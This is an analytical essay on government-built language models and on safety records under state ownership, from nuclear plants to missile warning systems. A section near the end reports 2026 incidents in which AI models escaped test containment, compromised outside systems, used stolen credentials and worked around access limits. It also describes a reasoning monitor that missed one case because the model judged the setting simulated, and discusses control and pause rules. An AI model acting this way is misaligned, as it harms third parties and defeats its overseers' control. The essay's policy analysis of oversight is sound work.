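Only a few companies can build a frontier language model, whereas many could have written the FBI's case-file system. The best model one year is also ordinary by the next. Several governments have nonetheless paid for their own language models since 2021, sometimes with public employees building them on publicly owned computers. These projects are the closest precedents for a government that wants to develop frontier AI itself.

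These models can be compared by the amount of computation used to train them. A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text, and training adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. Developers measure the computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single calculation such as one multiplication. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of text needs about 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

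### Early attempts, 2021 to 2023

In June 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit laboratory supported by the science ministry and the city government, presented Wu Dao 2.0. It had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3, the best-known language model of the time. This ratio overstates Wu Dao's advantage, because the model used only a small part of its parameters to process each token. The academy's training software could run on both graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used for nearly all AI training, and a Chinese-made Sunway supercomputer. The academy did not publish enough detail for outsiders to calculate the training compute.

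Wu Dao's most important result was probably the people it trained. Tang Jie, the Tsinghua University professor who led it, had also co-founded the company now called Z.ai. Yang Zhilin, who worked on the project, later founded Moonshot AI. Both companies now release some of China's best-known open-weight models.

France mostly provided computing power. In 2022 its public research bodies gave computing time worth about €3 million on the Jean Zay supercomputer near Paris to BigScience, a collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers that the company Hugging Face coordinated. BigScience used 384 Nvidia GPUs for less than four months to train BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters that covered 46 human languages. BLOOM was about the size of GPT-3, and anyone could download it.

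BLOOM also shows how quickly a plan can go out of date. Its developers trained it on about two tokens per parameter. In March 2022, the month training began, the private laboratory DeepMind published evidence that training on about 20 tokens per parameter made much better use of the same compute. BLOOM did worse than the best private models on most English tests, but it achieved its developers' main aim of showing that researchers could build a large model in the open.

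Abu Dhabi's government came closest to the frontier. Its Technology Innovation Institute (TII) employed the researchers and rented the computers from Amazon. TII's Falcon 40B led Hugging Face's ranking of open models in mid-2023. That September, TII released Falcon 180B, trained on 3.5 trillion tokens with up to 4,096 Nvidia GPUs. By TII's own account, Falcon 180B performed between OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, depending on the test.

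TII then turned to much smaller models. The largest of its Falcon-H1 models, released in May 2025, had 34 billion parameters. In January 2026 it added a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, which it said did as well as models several times that size. Small models are cheap to run and useful for Arabic, which larger developers had served poorly. But they cannot do everything a frontier model can, so the change meant TII was no longer trying to match the leaders.

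### Apertus

Switzerland's Apertus is the clearest case of a model that public institutions built themselves. Researchers at two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, designed it and trained it on Alps, the national supercomputer in Lugano. The group of federal institutes that includes both universities had put 20 million francs into the wider research program. The project still ran on American hardware, since the American company HPE supplied Alps, which has 10,752 Nvidia GPUs.

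*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers used only openly available text and left out websites whose owners had opted out of AI training, including text copied before the owner opted out. They also ignored some tokens during training to keep the model from memorizing long passages. The text covered 1,811 languages, and about 40% of it was not in English. The developers published the data, the code and intermediate versions of the model along with the finished one.

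Training the larger model, which has 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens was the biggest job Alps had ever run, and it exposed faults that ordinary scientific programs had not. A bug in the GPU driver made performance unpredictable, a flaw in the operating system crashed machines, and the storage was too slow. The center's engineers fixed these problems, some with suppliers, and the later stages ran steadily on up to 4,096 GPUs. The team estimates that it could now repeat the run in about 90 days. This is good evidence that a public computing center can learn to train a large model, one of the skills a government AI program would need.

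Apertus's developers called it the strongest fully open model on multilingual tests, but some early users called it unusable. Ibrahim (2026) reports in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that the largest version is still well behind open-weight models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning. The Zurich agency Liip tested Apertus for a service that answers citizens' questions and has not yet used it for clients. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss company that does use it, estimates that the first version was about two years behind the best US models when it came out in September 2025.

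Some users still had good reasons to choose Apertus. The canton of Ticino is adopting it to translate administrative documents, including those of its migration office, which handles personal papers in many languages and cannot easily send them to a foreign company. AI Singapore, a national research program, adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages because the program could check exactly what data the model was trained on. Apertus had more than 4 million downloads in its first year, though downloads are a poor guide to use. Its community lead knew of at least 70 outside deployments.

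Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies" (EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026)). This is consistent with the aims the team had stated from the start, which were openness, legal compliance and broad language coverage. Apertus met them. The aims also explain part of the gap, since a developer that refuses some of the available data usually gets a weaker model.

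Openness also makes a model less safe, because anyone who downloads it can retrain it to remove its safeguards. For this reason, Apertus's developers decided not to try to make it resist deliberate manipulation and left that to whoever runs the model. On HarmBench, which tests whether a model can be pushed into helping with harms such as cybercrime or chemical weapons, the larger Apertus model gave harmful answers in 32% of cases. The figure was 39% for Meta's Llama 3.3 but only 8% for EuroLLM, another publicly funded European model. State funding did not determine the result, because the public projects made different choices.

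### How large the gap is

The Apertus team put the model's training compute at 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The rule of thumb gives a similar figure, 6.3 × 10²⁴ (6 × 70 billion parameters × 15 trillion tokens). Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, estimated that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released two months before Apertus, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The table makes the same comparison for the earlier models, using the rule of thumb for BLOOM and Falcon.

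| State-backed model | Training FLOP | Leading private model | Training FLOP | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, July 2022 | 4 × 10²³ | Google's PaLM, April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | About 6 |
| Falcon 180B, September 2023 | 4 × 10²⁴ | OpenAI's GPT-4, March 2023 | About 2 × 10²⁵ | About 5 |
| Apertus 70B, September 2025 | 7 × 10²⁴ | xAI's Grok 4, July 2025 | About 5 × 10²⁶ | About 74 |

The figures for the newer private models are uncertain. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 relies on vague public statements by xAI, and it marks its figure of 1.5 × 10²⁶ for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, as speculative. The ratio against Claude Opus 4 is about 22, so the gap was still several times wider than Falcon's was two years earlier.

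At the speed of the Apertus run, a job the size of Grok 4's would occupy all of Alps for about seven years. Epoch AI also estimates that the compute behind leading models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, a 22-fold gap equals roughly 1.9 years of growth and a 74-fold gap about 2.7, which fits Magnolfi's estimate of two years. The gap has probably widened since. The July 2026 update, Apertus 1.5, added the ability to process images and sound, but according to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the larger model was trained on only 2 trillion more tokens. That is about 13% more text in a year when the leaders were probably using several times more compute.

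Compute is only part of the explanation. DeepSeek, a private Chinese company, released its V3 model in December 2024. By the rule of thumb, counting only the parameters that each token used, training V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half as much as Apertus. Yet in DeepSeek's tests, V3 performed about as well as the leading American models of the time. DeepSeek was free to use data that the Swiss team excluded, and it had spent much more on earlier experiments than on the final run.

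Most of the money goes to those experiments. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and expected to spend $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending before selling shares to the public in early 2026, and Epoch AI found that final training runs were a minority of their total too. In theory, a developer that follows others needs fewer experiments, which would help a state that started late. MiniMax's spending fitted this idea but Z.ai's did not, so there is too little evidence to base plans on it.

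### South Korea's elimination contest

South Korea, unlike Switzerland, set out to match the world's leading models. In June 2025 its Ministry of Science and ICT launched a competition to build a national model with at least 95% of the performance of the best (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). Companies built the models and kept control of the technical work. The state lent them Nvidia GPUs and eliminated teams after each round.

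| Date | Result |
|---|---|
| 2025 | Ministry selects five teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, Naver Cloud and NC AI |
| January 2026 | Naver Cloud and NC AI eliminated |
| February 2026 | Start-up Motif Technologies joins to fill a vacant place |
| August 2026 | Motif eliminated |
| February 2027 (planned) | Ministry picks two winners from the remaining three |

The outcome of the first round depended on what counted as a national model. The ministry decided that the entry from Naver, the country's largest search company, was not independent enough because it used a component from Alibaba's Qwen models.

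The second round was harder to defend because Motif came last overall despite outscoring its rivals on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used combination of tests. Motif's model scored 47, which the ministry said made it the best model from any country other than the United States and China. Upstage scored 37, SK Telecom 35 and LG 31, according to Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*. Motif filed an objection, asking the ministry to publish the detailed scores.

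The scoring system explains how this could happen. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) reports that benchmarks counted for 40 points out of 100, expert judgements for 35 and user ratings for 25. The index made up only 25 of the 40 benchmark points (안, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침*). If the ministry converted index scores proportionally, Motif's 16-point lead over LG on the index was worth just four points in the contest. The best and worst user ratings were five points apart, enough to cancel that lead.

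The ministry had a case for removing Motif, since a national model is of little use if nobody adopts it. SK Telecom and Upstage already had large services in which to deploy their models, whereas Motif was a small research company. The ministry also investigated a suspicion that teams had tuned their models to the published tests, and Artificial Analysis found no evidence of systematic memorisation. But the stated target was 95% of the performance of the best models, and Motif's model had come closest on the main public benchmark.

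The remaining teams each got about 1,000 Nvidia B200 GPUs for the second half of 2026, which the ministry valued at about 40 billion won ($30 million) per team. One B200 has roughly the computing power of two H100s, the older Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit, so each team had the equivalent of a little over 2,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's data centers have the equivalent of about 1.7 million. With so few chips, the three teams could not have been expected to keep pace, however well the ministry chose between them.

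The government has since come close to saying so. Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon said in August that the evaluation system lagged behind global standards. In October the ministry announced a separate frontier project worth 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion), to begin in March 2027. It said the arrival of Anthropic's Claude Mythos in April had changed the competition. The ministry asked the companies in the contest how to compete at that level, and they said it would take pooled resources (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*).

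The new project would give the state a much larger role. The government would take shares, possibly in a new company, so that the public could receive part of any returns. It would spend about 3.9 trillion won on 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs and the rest of its funding on training data. The companies would have to match that funding, bringing the total to about $7 billion, which is still less than OpenAI expected to spend on research compute in 2025 alone. The project's stated aim is to compete with the leading Chinese open-weight models, a more realistic target than the best American ones.

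The National Assembly still has to approve the money in its December budget vote. The ministry could then choose a developer by tender as early as February, and firms, universities or groups of them may apply (凤凰网's *韩国拟推4.7万亿韩元专项计划，明年3月起研发前沿AI大模型* (2026)). The original contest will continue, with more emphasis on industry-specific models. Experts quoted in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) doubt that both programs are needed. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects companies and agencies to choose the frontier model if it works. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wants the government to define its goal first, because "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different."

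Bae's answer is that many industrial uses need a cheaper, specialised model more than a very large one. That is a good reason to fund both kinds, but it is not the reason the government gave in 2025. Japan's ministry had a similar problem with the 1962 computer consortium, whose target IBM replaced before the work was finished. The Korean officials noticed the problem within about a year. Korea's ministry reports that all four teams in the contest's second round narrowed the gap with the best models, and the industry gained trained staff. Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung conceded that the contest had also left a "stigma" on the companies that lost, including one that the frontier project may now need.

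### Europe's shared models and computing centers

The European Union has spread its money among many projects. Universities and companies from several countries trained EuroLLM, which has up to 22 billion parameters, on a public supercomputer in Barcelona. Germany, Italy and Spain each backed a separate model with about 7 billion parameters. OpenEuroLLM, which began in 2025, brings together 20 organisations to build open models for the EU's official languages. Its budget is €37.4 million, and a little over half of that comes from the EU. OpenAI's expected spending on research compute in 2025 was more than 200 times the project's budget.

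These sums make sense for research and for languages that American companies neglect, but not for trying to catch the leaders, and the projects' plans mostly do not claim that goal. Politicians who present the projects as Europe's answer to OpenAI are setting them a goal they cannot meet with this funding.

The EU's larger investment is in computing. By October 2025 it had chosen 19 sites for "AI factories", which give researchers and young companies access to public supercomputers and technical help. The strongest machine in the network is Germany's JUPITER, built by Bull. It has about 24,000 Nvidia GPUs, more than twice as many as Alps. The next step is "gigafactories", which public and private investors would fund jointly. The European Commission's 2025 plan called for about 100,000 advanced AI chips in each.

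In November 2026 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that Europe plans seven gigafactories for about €30 billion, or about €4 billion each, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team*. Korea's budget works out at almost $290,000 per GPU, and at that price €30 billion would buy about 120,000 chips, not the planned 700,000. The Korean figure may cover buildings, power and several years of operation, and a gigafactory could use cheaper chips. Still, either the number of chips or the budget will probably have to change.

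The state would help pay for a gigafactory's machines, and private companies such as France's Mistral AI could rent time on them, so the EU would not become an AI developer itself. This avoids the problem that Korea ran into, because officials would not have to pick the best model. But they would still have to decide who gets to use the chips, and a center with no large customer could go half unused, as some of the US Energy Department's supercomputers did in 1998.

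### Why Beijing steers its private developers

China has more power over its companies than any of these governments has over theirs, and it started a large state-backed model project early. But its best open-weight models now come from companies rather than ministry laboratories, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, which grew out of a private hedge fund. Some of these companies are only partly private. Z.ai, for example, started at Tsinghua University, and several city governments' funds invested in it in 2025.

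The state both regulates and supports these firms. Developers must register a model with the authorities before offering it to the public, and regulators check how it answers political questions. Cities subsidise computing time. The central government's "AI Plus" policy encourages the use of AI across the economy, which brings the firms orders. The agency that oversees the largest state-owned companies presses those companies to build more computing capacity. The Cairo Review describes the result as a "strategic exoskeleton" around the industry.

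The same analysis gives reasons for Beijing to stop there. A company that answered mainly to officials could lose researchers, contacts abroad and the freedom to change plans quickly, and extra state compute might not make up for that. Chinese policy documents are consistent with this view, since they promise better pay for researchers, easier moves between companies and institutes, and support for private firms. A 2025 law confirmed the place of private business in the economy.

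Official promises are limited evidence, because Beijing has damaged its own technology companies before. In November 2020 regulators stopped the share offering of Ant Group, a payments company linked to Alibaba, days before trading was to begin, and in 2021 they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan. They did not take ownership of either company, which supports the view that Beijing prefers control to seizure. But these actions also show that it will accept a heavy economic cost to get its way.

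According to The Cairo Review, a state takeover of AI development in China would become more likely if one developer became indispensable and resisted guidance, if an AI system caused a serious incident, or if war broke out over Taiwan. It would also become more likely if there were evidence that American developers had passed a dangerous threshold while China still depended on firms with different priorities. Even then, according to the journal, officials would probably begin with tighter licences, more party supervision and compulsory access to models.

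The more immediate danger is that the state steers developers too far. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on chips from China's Huawei. After repeated technical failures, the company went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's only to run the model. China's own supply of chips is also still limited. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimated that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia had 7% of the AI computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Beijing has good strategic reasons to want a domestic chip supply, but in this case the policy delayed the model's release by months.

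## Safety under state ownership: reactors, weapons plants and warning computers

The language models that states have built so far are too weak to do much harm. A government project at the frontier would be more dangerous, yet safety is one of the main arguments for it, because a government does not need to please investors or beat a competitor to market. Governments have owned other dangerous technologies for about 80 years, so we can check whether state ownership made them safer.

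The best evidence comes from organisations with the same owner. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency, took over the US atomic bomb program in 1947. It owned the laboratories that designed the Navy's reactors and the factories that made nuclear weapons, and companies ran both under contract. The Navy's reactors have an excellent safety record, while the factories left some of the worst contamination in the country. Ownership cannot explain the difference, but safety culture explains more of it. Safety culture is the shared habits by which an organisation notices, reports and corrects dangers, even when this delays its schedule.

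### The Navy's reactors

Hyman Rickover took charge of the Navy's reactor program in 1949 and ran it until 1982. He held one post in the Navy and another in the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), so he could request something as a naval officer and approve it as an AEC official. His office controlled the reactors' design, operating rules, crew training and repairs. A shipyard that wanted to use a cheaper part had to ask that office, which would be held responsible if the reactor failed.

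Rickover's representatives at the laboratories and shipyards reported to him, not to the local managers. Ships had to report small faults as well as serious ones, so a bad valve on one submarine could prompt checks on others. In 1982 President Reagan fixed the director's term at eight years, and Congress later wrote this into law. A director can therefore usually outlast the officials who want a ship finished sooner.

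The Navy says its reactors have never had an accident, or released radioactivity that harmed anyone, in more than 70 years. This is the Navy's own assessment, and much of the data is secret, but a large release would have been hard to hide in the foreign ports its ships visit. However, the submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 men aboard, probably after a seawater pipe failed and the reactor shut down, leaving the crew without enough power to surface. The Navy then changed its procedure for restarting reactors and began certifying the parts of a submarine that keep the sea out.

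Other state-owned reactors did much worse. In January 1961 the Army's SL-1 reactor exploded at the AEC testing station in Idaho where the Navy also had a prototype, killing all three operators. Lifting one control rod too far by hand was enough to cause the explosion, and the rods had been sticking for weeks. That July the Soviet submarine K-19, which shipyards had built in a hurry to match the Americans, lost the coolant from one of its reactors, and eight of the crew died of radiation within weeks.

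Unlike other programs, the Navy had plenty of money, few designs, and crews who slept close to the reactor, which gave them a strong reason to report faults. It had no outside regulator, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses commercial reactors, only advises on naval ones. So an owner can regulate itself well, at least if the office that sets the technical rules does not also have to deliver on time. The board that investigated the 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia found that NASA's shuttle managers controlled both the safety requirements and the schedule. It recommended separating the two, with the Navy's program as one of its models.

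### Rocky Flats and Hanford

Rocky Flats, near Denver, made the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons from 1952. Dow Chemical ran the plant until 1975, when Rockwell took over. For about a decade the plant kept thousands of drums of plutonium-contaminated oil in an open field, where many of them leaked. The public did not learn that plutonium had left the site until independent scientists tested nearby soil after a fire in 1969. The Atomic Energy Commission then conceded that the drums were the main source of the contamination.

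Hanford, in Washington state, made plutonium from 1944. Its plants released more than 700,000 curies (a unit of radioactivity) of radioactive iodine, most of it in the first few years. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station released fewer than 30 curies. Iodine settles on pasture, passes into milk and collects in the thyroid, especially in children. In December 1949 Hanford deliberately released thousands of curies overnight to help the military learn how to detect Soviet plutonium factories. Nobody told the neighbors until 1986, when the Department of Energy, which had inherited the plants, published thousands of pages of old documents.

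Secrecy kept this information from people who could have objected. State inspectors could not enter freely, and neighbors did not know what to test for. Production targets gave managers a reason to put off repairs, since officials in Washington noticed late shipments but not leaking drums. The AEC and later the Department of Energy also wrote the rules, paid the contractors and checked whether they complied. Until a federal court ruled against it in 1984, the department maintained that hazardous-waste law did not cover its weapons plants.

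In June 1989 federal agents raided Rocky Flats, a federally owned plant. Rockwell, the contractor that ran it, pleaded guilty in 1992 to ten environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million, but no government official faced charges. James Watkins, the energy secretary at the time of the raid, was a retired admiral who had served on nuclear submarines under Rickover's program. He said that the department had treated production and safety as incompatible goals, and announced that at least 51% of contractors' performance fees would depend on environment, safety and health, which suggests that the fees had previously depended mostly on other things.

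### Separating the regulator from the owner

The AEC also had a conflict of interest over commercial reactors, because a 1954 law required it both to promote nuclear power and to protect the public from its dangers. In 1965 its experts estimated that the worst accident at a large reactor could kill 45,000 people, but the AEC did not publish the estimate until 1973. At hearings in 1972, researchers from its own laboratories testified that they doubted the AEC's methods for showing that emergency cooling would work.

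In 1974 Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission. Regulation of commercial reactors went to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has no duty to promote nuclear power. The weapons plants went to another agency, which soon became part of the Department of Energy, so the same agency still owned and regulated them.

That lasted until 1988, when Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB). AllGov's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* traces the decision to press reports of contamination and safety violations at the plants. The Spokesman-Review puts more weight on public trust after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Both probably mattered, since one of Hanford's reactors used graphite, as Chernobyl's did, and the 1986 accident made that reactor much harder to defend.

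The board has up to five members, all nuclear-safety experts, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. It can inspect the plants, demand reports and publish recommendations, and the energy secretary must reply in writing. But the secretary can reject a recommendation, and even if the board finds an imminent danger, only the president can overrule the department. For years the board was still more effective than these limits suggest. According to AllGov, the department had never formally rejected a recommendation, presumably because a public rejection would have been embarrassing.

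### The safety board since 2025

The board has lacked a quorum since January 2025, when its chair retired and left two members, one too few (ExchangeMonitor, *With Connery departure, DNFSB slips to 2 members, loses quorum*, 2025). The acting chair's term ended that October, and Congress has barred most members from staying on after their terms expire (GAO, *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*). Patricia Lee has been the only member since October, according to Shetty's *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (2025).

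The board's staff of about 110 have continued to inspect the plants. Before leaving, the acting chair delegated some powers to senior officials, including the power to demand reports from the department, ExchangeMonitor reported. But without a quorum the board cannot issue formal recommendations. *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), a post on the campaign site nuclear-news, blames administrations of both parties for leaving the seats empty.

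The board has also had trouble getting information. During the 2025 government shutdown, the department sent home most of the federal staff of its nuclear-weapons agency for the first time in recent history, while contractors continued nuclear operations (DNFSB, 2026). In January 2026, DNFSB told Congress that the energy secretary had not formally refused any request but that responses were late. By late April, an old dispute over access to staff and records, apparently settled four years earlier, had returned (ExchangeMonitor, *DOE tightens DNFSB investigative access*). Over the summer, the chair told Congress in a letter that the department had denied the board unredacted reports from top officials, schedules of highly hazardous work and operational databases (Neugeboren, 2026, *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*).

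In August the department also reorganised the citizens' board that had advised on Hanford's cleanup for more than 30 years. The Department of Energy's *DOE Strengthens Hanford Advisory Board, Empowers Local Community* (2026) describes this as a way to hear more from people who live near the site. The Spokesman-Review's *‘Highly disrespectful.’ White House to pick who will advise feds on Hanford* (2026) reports that the department acted unilaterally and that the White House will choose the members.

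Outsiders would therefore probably take longer to find out if the plants had become more dangerous, though none of this proves that they have. This comes as Los Alamos is increasing its production of plutonium cores.

### False missile warnings

The military's warning computers failed more publicly. On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that had used SAGE to defend against bombers, showed a large Soviet missile attack. Missile crews went on higher alert. Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command plane, without him aboard. Officers checked the satellite and radar data directly, found no sign of an attack, and ended the alarm after about six minutes. Simulated attack data, by most accounts from a training tape, had got into the live system.

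On June 3, 1980, some U.S. missile-warning screens showed two incoming missiles and then 220, while others showed none. Bomber crews started their engines. The fault came back three days later, and engineers traced it to a chip that cost less than a dollar. NORAD's computers constantly sent messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, to show that the lines were working. The faulty chip turned some of the zeros into twos.

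A Senate report that October counted 147 false alarms in 18 months that were serious enough for officers to assess whether an attack was under way. The General Accounting Office's 1981 report, *NORAD's Missile Warning System: What Went Wrong?*, blamed years of poor management. The Pentagon had made NORAD use a standard computer that did not suit its work. NORAD also had nowhere else to test software, so it ran tests on the live system. NORAD then built a separate test center, stopped checking its communication lines with messages that looked like attack warnings, and added error checks that would catch a corrupted number.

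The satellites and radars were separate from the faulty computers, so officers could use them to check the warning. The state then fixed the problems fairly quickly, with outside investigators watching. Newspapers had reported the first alarm almost at once, whereas Hanford's neighbors waited 37 years to hear about the 1949 release. Both systems were secret and government-owned, but it is much harder to hide bombers starting their engines than radioactive iodine in milk.

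### Parnas and software nobody could test

In 1983 Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a system to shoot down Soviet missiles. The Pentagon asked a panel of computer scientists how the system's software should work. One member, David Parnas, an authority on software design who had long advised the Navy, resigned in June 1985. He explained why in eight short essays, published that year as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*.

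Parnas did not claim that the software would certainly fail. He argued that nobody could ever have good reason to trust it.

1. The designers could not specify what the software must do, because the Soviet Union would choose the missiles and decoys and could change them.
2. Nobody could test the whole system under realistic conditions, since that would take a nuclear war.
3. A battle would last an hour or so, which left no time to find and correct errors. Other large programs become reliable because users run into the errors and programmers fix them.
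4. Extra strength makes a bridge safer, but a program has no equivalent margin. One wrong character can make all of it fail.

Parnas concluded that the United States could not give up its own missiles if it could not trust the system, so the defence would not achieve its purpose.

The rest of the panel replied in December 1985 in what became known as the Eastport report. They agreed that the contractors' proposed centralised designs would not work. But they thought the software was feasible if many battle stations worked almost independently, because engineers could test each station separately and the failure of one would not bring down the others. Parnas answered that stations running the same program would share its errors, and that tests of single stations would not show how thousands behaved together in a war.

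Nobody built the system, so events did not settle the argument. The panel had a good answer to the concern that a single failure could bring down the whole system, but a weak one to the lack of realistic tests. The two sides also addressed different questions, since the panel asked whether engineers could build something useful and Parnas asked whether anyone could know that it would work.

Parnas was a consultant with a university job, and he could make his case without classified information. A government employee inside a secret program would have found it much harder to resign and publish.

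### The AI companies' record in 2026

In 2026 the leading AI companies also had failures of testing and containment. Like the AEC, they largely wrote and enforced their own rules. Gibbons (2026) warns in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear comparisons can mislead AI policy, but it is still reasonable to ask who could stop the work and who heard about the faults.

During internal cybersecurity tests in mid-2026, OpenAI's models got around the controls that isolated them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's research systems, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run.

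On September 20 an internal OpenAI research model found a gap in the filtering of internet addresses and escaped from a restricted training environment. The mechanism for stopping it also failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during four cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment left them connected. In the worst case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used stolen credentials to reach a security company's database. Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents on July 30 and described them as closer to operational failures. In September it disclosed the fourth and withdrew that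 explanation. It now thought the models had misread evidence in ways that seemed to justify continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks.

The September review supports part of Parnas's case. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed problems this serious, because none had combined mixed signals about whether the setting was real with a task that had no permitted solution. A new monitor that Anthropic was trying out, which reads a model's written reasoning, missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to classify the setting as simulated. The monitor relied on the model it was supposed to watch, whereas NORAD's officers could check with a radar. Other Anthropic monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught the same behavior reliably.

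On October 9 Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious cases in which Claude had exploited a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around access limits. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic briefed the White House, notified the agencies and ended live web access for its internal evaluations. The White House then directed AI companies to secure their systems, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Anthropic judged that the cases it had found so far had minimal real-world impact. Outsiders cannot easily check this because Anthropic did not name the organisations, partly at their request.

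OpenAI has since written stricter rules. By August it required staff to pause any activity that its monitors flagged as a likely breach of a critical security boundary, unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, adds a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reports that training now runs without live internet access and that a halt order must stop a research model's output within 35 seconds. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says four outside organisations have begun to examine its models and safeguards from inside the company, under rules on conflicts of interest and publication.

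The AI companies have a much better record on disclosure than the weapons plants. They published within months what the AEC would probably have classified, though outsiders know only about the incidents the companies found and chose to report. No regulator can order the companies to pause or stop them from relaxing their own rules, and competition makes those rules harder to keep. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers. According to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, Sam Altman has discussed a joint pause with rival companies, but agreement may be difficult.

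### Safeguards for a single government project

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) argues in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that a government project would have no domestic rivals, so it could keep expensive rules without losing customers. The report takes no position on whether the government should centralise AI development. It proposes seven safeguards based on interviews with experts. Three concern tracking rival countries, developing ways to verify treaties, and limiting how far AI may speed up the project's own research. The other four cover who can stop the work and who hears about problems.

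| Safeguard | Proposed rule | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Any technical employee can halt a training run, and longer halts need approval from higher up | OpenAI's 30-minute rule |
| Reporting | Staff report at fixed intervals, after each set increase in compute and whenever a model shows a listed ability | The Navy's fault reports |
| Board | Technical experts must approve each large training run and the main internal uses of a model | The weapons plants' safety board, which can only advise |
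| Audit | An internal auditor checks the safety work, and a separate team estimates the risk | The General Accounting Office's review of NORAD |

A rule letting staff pause work is the easiest to write, and it has good precedents outside government. Any worker on a Toyota production line, for example, can pull a cord to stop the line. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that a saboteur could abuse this power, and suggests requiring senior approval for pauses of more than about an hour. Junior staff will still not use the power if it damages their careers. The report therefore proposes a channel for dissent, modelled on one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in which three reviewers hear a complaint and a stand-in can speak for an anonymous employee. It notes that agencies have sometimes retaliated against dissenters despite rules forbidding this, and that no court has tested whether whistleblower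 law protects people who use such channels.

The proposed board is much stronger than the DNFSB, because Congress would give it the power to refuse. But the president would probably appoint its members, as with the boards it is modelled on, and could leave seats empty, as has happened at the DNFSB. When the DNFSB lacks a quorum, work at the weapons plants continues. Under the proposed rules the project would have to stop, since a model could not pass a checkpoint without a supermajority of the board (four votes, if it has five members and a two-thirds rule). This is the safer default, and it gives a president who wants the project to continue a strong reason to fill the seats, though not necessarily with people who would refuse. Legal independence also did not protect a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whom Trump dismissed in June 2025.

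The board would also have the same access to data centers, people and information as the contractors on site. The DNFSB has a legal right of access, but the department still withheld records from it in 2026. A stronger rule would bar the next training run while a request for information was overdue, so that delay would hurt the project more than the board. Secrecy would also make outside help scarcer. The project might employ most of the people who understand frontier models, and hardly anyone outside it could check its work the way METR and other groups now check the work of OpenAI and Anthropic.

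The claim about racing is only partly right, because a single project would end the race between American companies but could still race a rival country. The weapons plants had no American competitors, but their managers were racing the Soviet Union, and the government that set their production targets was also responsible for their safety. Hastings-Woodhouse recognises that fear of a rival country could lead a project to accept more risk, and wants its leaders to keep the option of giving up the goal. The report would let the president halt training at once, but it says little about a president who wants to continue against the board's advice.

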